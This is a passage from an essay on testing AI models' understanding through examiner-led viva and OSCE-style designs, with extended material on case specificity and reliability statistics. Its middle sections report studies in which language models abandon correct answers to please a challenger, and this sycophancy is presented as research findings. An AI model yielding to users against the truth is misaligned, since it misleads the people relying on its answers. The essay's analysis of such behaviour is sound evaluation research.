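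These researchers wanted to know whether models can act as doctors, so their results need careful interpretation as evidence about understanding. In all four experiments the candidate asks the questions, whereas in Turing's viva the examiner does. Choosing a question that will separate two diseases requires some grasp of what each disease would cause, so interviewing well is evidence of understanding. Interviewing badly is much weaker evidence against it, because models may have had little practice at asking questions. Ravenda and colleagues point out that training mostly rewards models for answering complete questions. Google, by contrast, trained a system called AMIE specifically for diagnostic conversations.

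*LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Turing's arrangement, because the examiner asks the questions. It turns 1,407 recent case reports into 6,605 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. The questions follow a patient from first visit to long-term care, with new findings at each stage. A case counts as correct only if the candidate gets every question right. The best model, OpenAI's o3, got 35.7 per cent of cases right, slightly above mid-ranking hospital doctors and below the most senior. The strict scoring makes this sound worse than it is, because with nearly five questions per case, a model that got each question right 80 per cent of the time would score about the same.

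LiveClin asks the same questions whatever the candidate says, and it does not compare written tests with conversation. It does offer evidence about memory, because GPT-5 scored 45.0 per cent on older cases and nearly 10 points less on cases published after its training data ended. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap partly to cases that had leaked into the training data and partly to medical knowledge that was too new for the model.

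Few experiments use an examiner that asks follow-up questions. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (Church, Drake and Harris, 2025) describes a language model that reads a student's essay and asks four or five questions, each based on the previous answer, to judge whether the student wrote it. In the published demonstration, the only candidate was Drake, who defended an essay he had written as an undergraduate. The model reported 95 per cent confidence that he was the author. Nobody was examined on someone else's essay, so the demonstration cannot show whether the questions would identify a student who hadn't written the essay.

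### Hints from the examiner

An examiner who reacts to answers also gives hints, as Clever Hans's questioner did with his posture. Church and colleagues admit that their AI examiner affirms answers too often. It began one question by telling Drake that he had correctly pointed to a certain parable, then mentioned that many scholars read the huge debt in the story as hyperbole. Drake began his reply by calling the hyperbole the key to interpreting the parable. He probably knew that already, but nobody could tell from the transcript whether he did.

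Questions written in advance can also give away answers. In the sample case that Wang and colleagues print, the candidate first has to interpret images of a woman's painful knee. A later question opens by stating that she has a highly malignant bone tumour, and the next one names it. Under the strict scoring, these disclosures can't make up for an earlier mistake, but right answers to the later questions still don't show that the candidate could have worked out the diagnosis. A simulated patient can also give away too much. Ravenda and colleagues had theirs answer only what the candidate asked, because a patient who told the whole story at the first open question would turn the encounter back into a written case.

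Even asking "Are you sure?" can be a hint. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave small open models four-option questions and replied to every answer, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When it could write a full reply, Qwen3-4B corrected 43.2 per cent of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6 per cent of its right ones. If a is the share of first answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers corrected and k the share of right answers abandoned, the challenge changes accuracy by (1 − a)c − ak. Qwen3-4B started at 66 per cent accuracy, so it gained 5.7 percentage points.

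Most human examiners would challenge only the answers that sounded wrong. The model would then lose no marks on its right answers, and its score would rise by nearly 15 points, to about 81 per cent. An examiner can avoid inflating the score this way by challenging right and wrong answers equally often and marking the first answer separately from the second.

The candidate also needs enough space to reply. When Lee limited replies to 96 tokens (a few dozen words), Qwen3-4B corrected only 12.3 per cent of its mistakes and the challenge no longer helped. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges led models to abandon right answers without correcting wrong ones. Its questions had short factual answers, and perhaps further reasoning lets a model fix a calculation but not supply a fact it never learned.

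### Giving way under challenge

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. It matters in a viva because a model that has answered correctly may switch to a wrong answer when the examiner tests it with a bad objection.

*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) measured this with arguments instead of expressions of doubt. The researchers had models write short arguments for wrong options on 2,052 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. In a new session, a model answered the question, and if it was right, the researchers showed it one of the arguments and asked again. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3 per cent of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 (from late 2025) 23.4 per cent, and Qwen3.5-35B 17.5 per cent, the lowest rate of the seven models. The rate rose by an average of 7.1 percentage points when the models were told that they had written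 the argument themselves. All the models ran with their reasoning modes switched off, so the figures may overstate how often they would abandon correct answers with reasoning on.

A single rate of this kind can hide very different behaviour. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations with eleven leading commercial models about 760,000 times. They paired each replay that included a challenge with one that left it out, because models sometimes change their answers when simply asked again. They also gave six of the models arithmetic problems, where a change of answer is either a correction or a mistake.

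Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually responded to a challenge on these problems by redoing the calculation. Under most of the polite challenges, the share of its replies that showed working rose from 15 per cent to between 70 and 91 per cent, and the great majority of those replies reached the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work, and it was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. An examiner who only counted changed answers would judge both models unreliable and miss that Sonnet was checking its work while Haiku was yielding to the challenge.

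The wording of the challenge matters too. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. Across the models, sensitivity to one kind of challenge barely predicted sensitivity to the other. Two examiners who word their challenges differently could therefore rank the same models quite differently.

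Keeping an answer when challenged does not prove that a model understands it either. Huang and Zhang inserted worked solutions into Sonnet 4.6's earlier replies. A full correct solution made the model much less likely to abandon the right answer. A solution with one deliberate error also made it less likely to abandon the resulting wrong answer, but the effect was smaller. The model still corrected that answer in 57 per cent of replies under one challenge and 38 per cent under another.

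A model that gives way when challenged may still have understood its answer. Nikeghbal and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and Khashabi in which models deferred to a counterargument in conversation even though they could pick out the correct response when they saw both side by side. Linguists would call this a failure of performance rather than competence, and many students would also give way to a professor. It would still be a serious fault in a doctor, so an examiner should record it, but separately from a failure to know the answer.

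### A station on opportunity cost

Suppose an examiner begins a station on opportunity cost, a basic idea in economics, by asking for a definition. A good answer is that the opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative it rules out. This answer is very weak evidence that the candidate understands the idea, since every introductory textbook has such a sentence, but it commits the candidate to a definition that the examiner can use later.

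The examiner then asks whether each of two cases involves an opportunity cost. A retired couple live in a house they own and could let for £1,500 a month, and say that living there costs them nothing. A firm paid £5,000 last year for a machine it cannot resell, and counts that £5,000 as a cost of using the machine tomorrow. The couple's forgone rent is an opportunity cost, but the firm's £5,000 is not, because the money is gone whatever the firm does. A candidate who relies on the shortcut "a cost is money that somebody pays" will get both wrong. A candidate who guesses will get both right a quarter of the time, so the examiner also asks for reasons.

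Next, the candidate has to invent an example. The examiner forbids whatever the candidate has relied on so far, probably money, and asks for at least three options. The candidate might describe a nurse with a free hour who would most like to sleep, then to swim, then to phone a friend. If she sleeps, her opportunity cost is the swim. A candidate who says it is both the swim and the phone call contradicts its own definition, which counts only the best alternative. A correct example shows that the candidate can apply the idea to a case it constructs, and the ban on money makes it harder to reuse a textbook example.

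The examiner now offers a faulty example to repair. Tom goes to a free concert on Saturday afternoon. He could have spent that time working a shift for £120 or giving a lesson for £80, so the concert costs him £200. The obvious repair is to change £200 to £120, because he could not have done both. The examiner then asks the candidate to keep the £200 and change the story instead. If the lesson is in the morning and the concert lasts all day, Tom gives up both, and £200 is right. A candidate who finds this second repair knows which fact made the figure wrong and has not just remembered a rule against adding alternatives together.

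The examiner then returns to the original story and objects that the concert costs Tom nothing, because he never had the £120 and so cannot have lost it. The candidate should answer that Tom could have had the money and chose not to. A merely stubborn candidate would also reject this objection, so the examiner follows with a good one, that the employer had already cancelled the shift before Tom decided. The opportunity cost is now £80. A candidate who accepts both objections may just be agreeable, and one who rejects both is not listening. Rejecting the bad objection and accepting the good one shows that the candidate responds to reasons.

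If the candidate gives in to the bad objection, the examiner can start a new session, show the candidate both answers without favouring either, and ask which is right. Choosing £120 would suggest that the candidate understood the point but had deferred to the examiner.

For an unfamiliar case, the examiner might use a space probe with fuel for one last manoeuvre. Its controllers can photograph a moon, fly through a comet's tail or leave the probe where it is to relay signals, and they value the options in that order. The examiner then says that a fault has ruled out the comet, and asks what happens to the opportunity cost of photographing the moon. The opportunity cost falls from the value of the comet flight to the value of relaying signals. If the fault had ruled out relaying instead, the opportunity cost would have stayed the same.

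A candidate that gets this right can apply the idea where there are no prices and nobody is shopping or working, and can say what would be different if one fact changed. A candidate that fails here after doing well with Tom probably cannot apply the idea far beyond the usual examples. The examiner needs a new case for every examination, because a published case may turn up in the next model's training text.

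## Case specificity: why success on one case says little about the next

A station tests a candidate on only one case, however good its questions are. Researchers studying something else found in the 1970s that performance on one case is a poor predictor of performance on the next.

### Elstein's discovery

Two research groups, at Michigan State University and at McMaster University in Canada, watched experienced doctors and students question simulated patients. The Michigan State participants thought aloud as they worked, while those at McMaster watched a recording afterwards and recalled what they had been thinking. According to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, the groups wanted to find the reasoning process that made experts good, so that medical schools could teach it.

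They found a process that doctors and students shared. Within a few minutes of meeting a patient, both groups thought of several possible diagnoses, then looked for facts that would support or exclude each one. Norman (2005) reports in *Research in clinical reasoning* that the experts' early ideas were better than the students', though the experts didn't have more of them or think of them sooner. The accuracy of these early ideas strongly predicted the final diagnosis.

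Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka, who published the Michigan State work as a book in 1978, also found that success on one problem poorly predicted success on another. The correlations between problems were typically about 0.1 to 0.3. Suppose half the candidates solve each of two cases, and the correlation is 0.2. Then 60 per cent of those who solve the first case will solve the second, but so will 40 per cent of those who fail the first.

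These results were hard to reconcile with a general skill of clinical problem-solving, which should carry over from a patient with chest pain to a patient with a rash but apparently did so only weakly. Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, point out that successful and unsuccessful diagnosticians both test hypotheses, so accuracy seems to depend less on strategy than on mastery of the content. They add that case specificity showed the limits of teaching a general strategy.

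Eva (2004), in *What every teacher needs to know about clinical reasoning*, notes that success on one case fails to predict success on the next even within a specialty, and concludes that teachers should not treat reasoning ability as a fixed trait. He agrees that some doctors are better diagnosticians than others, but compares them to readers, whose performance also varies from test to test. When psychologists gave people eleven reading tests, 56 per cent of the good readers did badly on at least one, and 58 per cent of the poor readers did very well on at least one.

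Later experiments have produced similar figures. In *Do different response formats affect how test takers approach a clinical reasoning task?*, the average correlation between accuracy on any two of six cases, which included pneumonia and fluid on the lungs, was only 0.09. The correlations ranged from slightly negative to 0.28. Over 90 per cent of participants recognised the pneumonia, which may have lowered the average, because a case that almost everybody gets right cannot separate strong candidates from weak ones.

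The problem persists when candidates are questioned live. In 1992 the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Canada examined internal medicine specialists orally in a morning and an afternoon session. *Content specificity and oral certification examinations* reports that the examiners agreed with one another acceptably well, but that generalisability from one session to the other was only 0.30 to 0.47, depending on the skill. Examiners who agree about a candidate's performance in one session can therefore still be wrong about how the candidate will do in the next.

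### Splitting marks into variance components

A small invented example shows how researchers measure case specificity. Four students sit the same four stations, each worth ten marks.

| Student | Headache | Chest pain | Rash | Back pain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Ben | 6 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Cara | 9 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Dev | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

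Ana and Ben have the same average, but an examiner who saw only the headache station would think Ana much better, and one who saw only the chest pain station would prefer Ben.

Generalisability theory, the statistical method that examination researchers use for such tables, treats each mark as a sum:

mark = overall average + candidate effect + case effect + leftover

The overall average is 6. Ana's average and the headache station's average are each 1 mark higher, so her expected mark for the headache is 8. She scored 10, a difference of 2. Her expected mark for the chest pain is also 8, but she scored 6, a difference of −2.

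The next step is to estimate the variance components, which are the amounts of variation that come from each source. The squares of the 16 leftovers add up to 36. Only 9 of the leftovers are free to vary once the averages are fixed, so the leftover component is 36/9 = 4.

The students' averages differ from 6 by 1, 1, 0 and −2. The squares of these differences add up to 6, and dividing by 3 gives a variance of 2. Some of that variance is luck, because a student's leftovers do not cancel out completely. Averaging over four stations divides the leftover variance of 4 by four, leaving 1, so the candidate component is 2 − 1 = 1. The same calculation for the stations also gives 1.

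The total is 6. Candidates account for a sixth of it, cases for a sixth and leftovers for two thirds. The expected correlation between any two stations is the candidate component divided by the sum of the candidate and leftover components, or 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, which is in the middle of Elstein's range. The case component doesn't affect the correlation because a hard station lowers everybody's marks equally.

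The table doesn't show what causes the leftover variation. Ana may know less about chest pain than about headaches, or she may just have performed badly in those eight minutes. An examiner could find out by giving her the same station again, but she would remember the first attempt. An AI model doesn't remember earlier runs, so an examiner can give it the same station ten times and measure how much of the variation is chance. Researchers studying medical students have mostly had to argue about this instead.

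### Knowledge, cases or noise

Elstein's explanation was that doctors know more about some diseases than others. If so, a student who knows the disease in a case should do well on all the questions about that case, and most of the variation should be between cases.

In *How specific is case specificity?*, Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006) examined case specificity using the marks of 6,342 graduating students in three Canadian examinations. Each examination had about 35 written cases, with questions on the key decisions in gathering information, diagnosis or treatment. The variance component for how students did on particular cases was 0.0195, less than a fifth of the average component for particular questions within a case (0.1106). About 80 per cent of the error variance, the variation that makes it harder to rank students, came from questions within the same case. For example, a student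 might well diagnose a patient correctly and then choose the wrong treatment.

This is a problem for Elstein's explanation, but the larger component also includes guesses, slips and misread questions. Each student answered each question only once, so the design cannot separate these from real gaps in knowledge.

Heart tracings provide a stricter test because many different tracings can show the same disorder. American students on an internal medicine placement read several tracings for each type of heart problem, and their performance varied mostly between tracings of the same problem rather than between problems. Belgian trainee general practitioners showed a similar pattern when they answered 159 questions, each a short case, grouped into 50 topics. Although the cases within a topic drew on much the same textbook knowledge, variation within topics produced more than 60 per cent of the error,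 and variation between topics less than 20 per cent.

Performance can vary even when the case stays the same. In a 1985 experiment by Norman and others, trainee doctors saw the same cases twice, played by a different simulated patient each time. Their two sets of diagnoses had an agreement of 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gaps in knowledge cannot explain this result, because a gap would have produced the same mistake both times.

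Kreiter and Bergus (2007), in *Case Specificity*, ask whether the effect might be an artefact of measurement. They compare measuring clinical skill with measuring a thumb. A reasonably competent person with a ruler will get nearly the same length every time. Clinical skill is much harder to define, and an OSCE measures it with a new task at every station, so the scores vary more. Psychologists then used this variation as evidence about how doctors think.

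Measurement error lowers the correlation observed between two tests. According to a formula the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the tests' reliabilities. If repeating either of two stations gave marks that correlated at only 0.4 with the first attempt, a true correlation of 0.5 between the two cases would appear as 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Part of Elstein's finding may therefore be noise, though nobody can say how much without repeated measurements.

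The cause of case specificity matters a great deal for judging whether a candidate understands, but it hardly matters to a medical school, because a single station is a bad guide to performance on others either way.

### Skills that do carry over

A correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 is small but not zero, and some researchers have tried to find out what performance on different cases has in common. *Clinical competence* (2007) compared three explanations for students' grades in oral examinations during their hospital placements: a single general ability, independent performance in each area, and a combination of general and specific abilities. Only the combination fitted the grades adequately.

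Examiners at OSCE stations often mark history taking, physical examination and communication separately, so researchers can follow one skill through many cases. In the marks of 350 third-year students, a model combining general skills and case-specific performance again fitted best. In 2008, Mattick and colleagues found that factors specific to a station's content accounted for 43 to 54 per cent of the variance in another clinical examination, and transferable skills for 13 to 16 per cent.

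A skill can transfer from case to case without reflecting understanding. A candidate who greets every patient politely and asks about allergies will collect some marks at every station without knowing much medicine. Language models are very good at such routines. If a model's communication marks are steady over 20 stations while its diagnosis marks vary widely, the communication marks are weak evidence of whether it understands the diseases.

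### Do AI models show the same pattern?

The most direct use of generalisability theory on recent models comes from safety research. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four benchmarks covering social bias, common misconceptions, refusing harmless requests, and sycophancy. The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds, which are programs that put a model through extra steps, such as splitting a question among several copies of it. The main experiment produced 60,112 scored answers.

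Gringras examined whether the models would keep their order on a combined safety score if other benchmarks and scaffolds replaced these. He analysed five models on four benchmarks under four conditions, leaving out a sixth model that had no sycophancy results. The reliability of the combined score was 0.251, far below the 0.7 to 0.8 that Khan and colleagues accept for important examinations. The largest source of random variation, at 58.8 per cent, was the combination of model and benchmark. Different models did well on different benchmarks, much as Ana did well on headaches and Ben on chest pain. Each figure averages hundreds of answers, so luck on individual questions can explain only a little of this.

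The estimate is very uncertain, however, because its 95 per cent interval runs from 0 to 0.879, or from useless to very good. With only five models, one unusual model can change the result. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark raised the reliability to 0.58, and a method that could include the sixth model gave 0.37. Gringras calculated that using twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds would bring the reliability to about 0.51.

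This result is also hard to apply to understanding, which Gringras did not set out to measure. His benchmarks test four kinds of behaviour, and there is no strong reason to expect a model that avoids racial stereotypes to also resist flattering its user. The medical equivalent would be a combined mark for surgery and bedside manner, whereas two headache cases should have much more in common.

A smaller experiment in the same paper tests this more directly, because the questions stayed the same and only the answer format changed. On 70 multiple-choice sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 gave the independent answer 57.1 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 42.1 per cent. When the models answered the same questions in their own words, GPT-5.2's rate rose slightly to 60.0 per cent, while Opus's rose to 75.0 per cent, overtaking it. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model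 marked the others, so some of the change may come from the marking.

### The evidence for a general factor

Results from ordinary benchmarks seem to contradict this. Spearman also noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a general intelligence explains the pattern. Researchers have since looked for a similar general factor in AI models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

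Studies that look for a general factor in AI models' scores usually find one. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed 19 models on five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. A single weighted total captured 90 per cent of the variation in their scores, compared with 40 to 60 per cent for tests of human intelligence. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variation.

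Other analyses also find that benchmarks have a lot in common, but that a single factor does not fully explain how their scores are related. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier analyses in which the average correlations between tests were 0.56 and 0.73. One identified three separate abilities, and the other found two factors. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) supports a single factor, but found that scores for mathematics and general knowledge were more closely related than that factor could explain, probably because the knowledge test contains some mathematics.

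These correlations are far higher than Elstein's, but he compared single cases, while a benchmark score averages hundreds or thousands of questions. Averaging removes most of the noise and unevenness in performance on single questions. If every pair of single questions correlated at 0.2, the total scores on two sets of 100 such questions would correlate at about 0.96. Benchmark scores can therefore show a strong general factor even when a model's performance on the next patient is unpredictable.

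The correlation between stations also depends on how widely the candidates range in ability. In the table of students, the candidate component was 1 and the leftover component 4. If the group had included a schoolchild and a professor, the candidate component might have been 16, and the correlation would have risen from 0.2 to 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.8 without anyone's performance becoming more even. Krakauer's 19 models extend from Llama 2, released in 2023, to far stronger reasoning models, and he warns that the older ones tend to be bad at everything and the newer ones good at everything. Gringras, by contrast, compared a few leading models of about the same age.

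Krakauer's own results offer some support for this. On a set of four benchmarks, the general factor explained 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that the newer reasoning models have become more specialised, but the most recent group contained only four models, too few to establish the trend.

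It is also unclear what the general factor is. Krakauer notes that models learn from overlapping text and that their developers work to improve scores on well-known benchmarks. Either could make scores rise together without any shared ability to reason. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which applies the same kind of analysis, likewise treats the comparison with human test-takers as mathematical, not cognitive. None of these analyses shows how one model does on several cases of the same disease, which an examiner needs to know to judge understanding.

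### What an uneven performance means

Suppose an examiner has two problems: choosing a gentamicin dose for a patient with failing kidneys, and assessing a patient with a sudden severe headache. She writes two versions of each problem, identical except that the patient is a teacher in one and a bus driver in the other. Three imaginary models answer each version ten times, starting fresh each time. The table shows how many answers are right.

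| Model | Kidneys, teacher | Kidneys, bus driver | Headache, teacher | Headache, bus driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Q | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| R | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Each model gets 21 of 40 answers right, so a benchmark would rank them equally. An examination that tried one version of each problem only once could not reliably distinguish them either.

Model P answers the same question differently from run to run. More runs would give a better estimate of its average but wouldn't make it more dependable. Model Q is reliable on kidneys but very poor on headaches. Under Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition, it could understand the first subject without understanding the second. An examiner could show this by reporting results for each subject separately.

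Only Model R looks like a pattern-matcher, because its answers depend on the patient's job, which has nothing to do with the dose. Noise cannot explain this, since the model gives much the same answer each time it sees the same case. Nor can a gap in its knowledge of kidneys, since it always gets the teacher's dose right. Variation between near-identical cases is therefore the most telling sign that a model is responding to the surface of a question, provided the variation persists across repeated runs and the detail the examiner changes is irrelevant. The patient's age would be a bad choice, since kidneys weaken as people get older.

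Irrelevant details can sway doctors too. Eva describes an experiment in which an irrelevant detail, such as a patient being a banker, affected the diagnosis of later patients who shared it. Elstein and Schwarz report that the position of a rash on the body can sway a diagnosis when it should make no difference. The students who read one heart tracing correctly and missed another of the same disorder behaved a little like Model R. Few people would conclude that doctors and medical students understand no medicine, so it would be unfair to conclude the same about a model from a few inconsistent answers.

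Doctors who usually rely on pattern recognition can, however, fall back on their knowledge of causes when it fails. Norman reports that experts seldom mention basic science in routine cases. But when he gave kidney specialists very difficult cases, they used far more of it than novices did and were much more successful. He also cites an experiment in which people who had learned the mechanism of a disease stayed accurate in their diagnoses over time, while the accuracy of those who had only memorised its features fell within a week.

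An examiner can check whether Model R also has knowledge it didn't use by asking it, in neutral words, how it chose the bus driver's dose. If the model works through how failing kidneys affect the drug and corrects the dose, it had the relevant knowledge but did not use it at first. If it explains the effect correctly but keeps the wrong dose, it has the kind of gap between explaining and applying that Mancoridis and colleagues described.

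## How many stations a reliable judgement needs

The usual remedy for case specificity is to examine each candidate on more cases. Researchers can use an examination's variance components to estimate how many cases it needs, without running longer versions of it.

### From one station to many

The marks of the four invented students, Ana, Ben, Cara and Dev, had a candidate component of 1 and a leftover component of 4. Averaging over n stations divides the leftover component by n and leaves the candidate component as it was. The generalisability coefficient is the candidate component's share of the total:

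generalisability coefficient = candidate component / (candidate component + leftover component / n)

The students' four stations give 1 / (1 + 4/4) = 0.5. Sixteen stations would give 1 / (1 + 4/16) = 0.8. A decision study repeats this calculation for different numbers of stations.

The older Spearman-Brown formula gives the same answer from r, the average correlation between two stations:

reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

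r was 0.2 for these students, so 16 stations again give 3.2 / (1 + 3) = 0.8. The table shows how many stations an examination needs at the low, middle and high end of the correlations that Elstein found between cases.

| Correlation between stations | For 0.7 | For 0.8 | For 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21 | 36 | 81 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 10 | 21 |

Each extra station adds less reliability than the one before. At a correlation of 0.2, four stations give a reliability of 0.5, another twelve raise it to 0.8, and another twenty raise it to 0.9. Both formulas assume that the new stations resemble the old ones in everything but their content, so a school can't expect these gains if the cases it adds are hastily written.

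### Where the target of 0.8 comes from

Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005), in *Assessing professional competence*, report that 0.80 is often the minimum acceptable reliability, though a licensing examination should do better. This threshold is a convention. Researchers often cite Jum Nunnally's 1978 textbook for such thresholds, and Lance, Butts and Michels (2006), in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, checked what he had written. He considered 0.70 sufficient in the early stages of research and 0.80 sufficient in basic research, where researchers study averages and correlations. For important decisions about individuals, he wanted at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95.

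Nunnally's reason was the size of the remaining error. The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between a candidate's mark and the candidate's average over many repeats of the examination. It equals the standard deviation of the marks multiplied by √(1 − reliability). If the marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is 4.5 points at a reliability of 0.8 and 3.2 points at 0.9. At 0.8, a candidate who scores 60 could plausibly have a long-run average anywhere from 51 to 69.

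Khan and colleagues' range of 0.7 to 0.8 is more lenient, perhaps because few schools could afford the 36 stations needed for a reliability of 0.9 when the correlation between stations is 0.2.

### When the candidates are alike

Including a schoolchild and a professor among the four students would raise the correlation between stations, and a more uniform class would lower it. Suppose the school runs 16 stations for a class whose candidate component is 0.25 instead of 1. The coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.25 / (0.25 + 4/16) = 0.5. The standard error is still half a mark, because the stations are as good as before, but the students are now close enough together that an error of this size can change the order of many of them. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, note that the standard error depends relatively little on the group tested.

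*Evaluation of the objective structured clinical examination* reports six years of an OSCE for trainees in nuclear medicine. The exam's reliability was 0.76 in 2020, 0.05 in 2023 and 0.69 in 2024, although average scores stayed between 86 and 91 per cent throughout. These high scores may explain the swings. When nearly all trainees do well, there is little difference between them to measure, and a slightly more uniform year could remove most of it.

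Even a long examination may rank leading AI models unreliably if they are almost equally good, so examiners should also report the standard error.

### What real OSCEs achieve

Most OSCEs have a reliability below 0.8. *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores* (Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett, 2011) combined 188 estimates of coefficient alpha from 39 studies. Alpha estimates reliability from a single sitting by measuring how closely the parts of an examination agree. The average alpha across stations was 0.66. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an examination with that reliability would need about twice as many stations to reach 0.8.

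Within a station, the average agreement between items on the marking scheme was higher, at 0.78. A school that checked only this agreement would therefore overestimate how well its results carry over to other cases.

Later reviews give similar figures. Al Ghaithi (2016), in *Reliability & Validity of the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)*, found a mean alpha of 0.70 across 49 studies, and *A systematic review and meta-analysis of measurement properties* found 0.55 for OSCEs in physical therapy.

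Some skills may need more stations than others, but the evidence conflicts on which. Brannick and colleagues found that communication was less consistent across stations than clinical skills, which suggests communication needs more stations. But Marwaha (2011), in *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills*, cites a study in which communication needed only two hours of testing to reach a reliability of 0.7, while history taking needed six.

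One large study reports much higher reliability than these reviews. In *Reliability analysis of the objective structured clinical examination using generalizability theory* (2016), Trejo-Mejía, Sánchez-Mendiola and colleagues examined 278 students in Mexico City at the end of their year as hospital interns. Each student went through 18 six-minute stations, in one of four versions of the examination. The published reliability coefficient is 0.93, compared with 0.51 to 0.78 for the earlier final examinations that the researchers cite.

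That figure does not match the study's own variance components. The component for students was 17.65 and the leftover component 187.37, so the usual formula gives a reliability of 17.65 / (17.65 + 187.37/18) = 0.63 for 18 stations. The researchers evidently calculated their coefficient in some other way, and 0.63 is the fairer number to compare with other OSCEs. By the same formula, a reliability of 0.8 would take 43 stations, or more than four hours without breaks. Differences between students made up only 4.8 per cent of the total variance. Trejo-Mejía and colleagues suggest that similar training had made the students more alike.

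Five Korean medical schools cut their OSCE from 12 cases to 8 in 2021, because the national licensing examination was about to shrink to 10 cases and they lacked the resources to run even 10. *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) examined whether the shorter version was reliable enough, using the marks of 439 students, who spent 12 minutes at each station. The reliability coefficient was between 0.69 and 0.71 on each of the four days, close to the 0.70 that the researchers had chosen as acceptable.

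The study shows only that 8 cases just about met a modest target, because nobody ran the 12-case version for comparison. If the schools had used 12 cases with the same 20 or so checklist items each, reliability would have been about 0.79, based on the variance components from the first day.

Park and colleagues recommend that the schools add checklist items rather than cases if they want higher reliability. They point out that items accounted for most of the variance and cases for hardly any, which resembles what Norman and colleagues found for questions within a case. But the ranking depends on whether different students find different cases hard, and the case component has no effect on it. Using the variance components from the first day, 240 items would give a reliability of about 0.79 if spread over 12 cases and 0.74 if spread over 8.

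Extra checklist items can also be worthless. Park and colleagues note that a student has many sensible questions to ask a parent who comes about a baby's vaccinations, but may have fewer for a woman with a bruised eye whose partner has hit her. Padding the second checklist would reward students for irrelevant questions. Extra items are attractive because they take fewer people than extra cases. Just two more cases would have required 32 more examiners and eight more simulated patients.

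### Oral examinations of equal length

An hour of testing can contain one long case or a dozen short stations, so a fair comparison of formats must give each the same testing time. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth collected estimates for nine formats, including these four.

| Format | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCE | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Oral examination on patient cases | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
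| Long cases | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Written patient simulations | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

When it lasted two hours or more, the oral examination was as reliable as the OSCE. But each row of the table comes from a single study, and the studies had different designs, so van der Vleuten and Schuwirth warn against making much of small differences between rows. The figure for long cases looks especially likely to be too high, because the Australasian physicians' long case, which also lasted an hour, had a reliability of only 0.38.

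Marwaha describes better evidence from a study by Wass and colleagues, in which some of the final-year students who took an OSCE also sat long cases with an examiner watching. With three and a half hours of history taking, the two formats were equally reliable. But long cases that fill several hours are a small circuit of long stations, no longer the traditional examination on one patient.

Stations can therefore be longer and fewer, within limits. Marwaha cites an OSCE for trainee surgeons that needed 38 stations of four and a half minutes, about three hours in total, to exceed a reliability of 0.8. Marwaha also cites an alternative with eight stations that took four hours. An examiner who wants 20 minutes of follow-up questions at every station could fit 12 stations into four hours. Van der Vleuten and colleagues estimate that any format needs at least three to four hours.

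### Many stations or many raters

A school with 18 interviewers could put them all in one room with each applicant, or give each interviewer a separate station. McMaster University in Canada tested the difference with the multiple mini-interview, an admissions interview in OSCE form. Applicants move between short stations where they might discuss the use of placebos, deal with a frantic stranger played by an actor, or help another applicant fold paper when neither can see the other. *An admissions OSCE* (2004) introduced the format and reported a reliability of 0.65 for 117 applicants at ten stations. An applicant's performance varied more from station to station than overall ability varied between applicants.

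Eva, Reiter and colleagues (2004), in *The Relationship between Interviewers' Characteristics and Ratings Assigned during a Multiple Mini-Interview*, then put two raters at each of nine eight-minute stations and tested 54 applicants, who were volunteers. With several raters at a station, the leftover component splits into two parts. One part (0.2872) reflects how well an applicant suits a station, and the other (0.8087) reflects how a particular rater sees that applicant there, together with chance. The candidate component was 0.2663. The coefficient for s stations with t raters each is:

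0.2663 / (0.2663 + 0.2872/s + 0.8087/(s × t))

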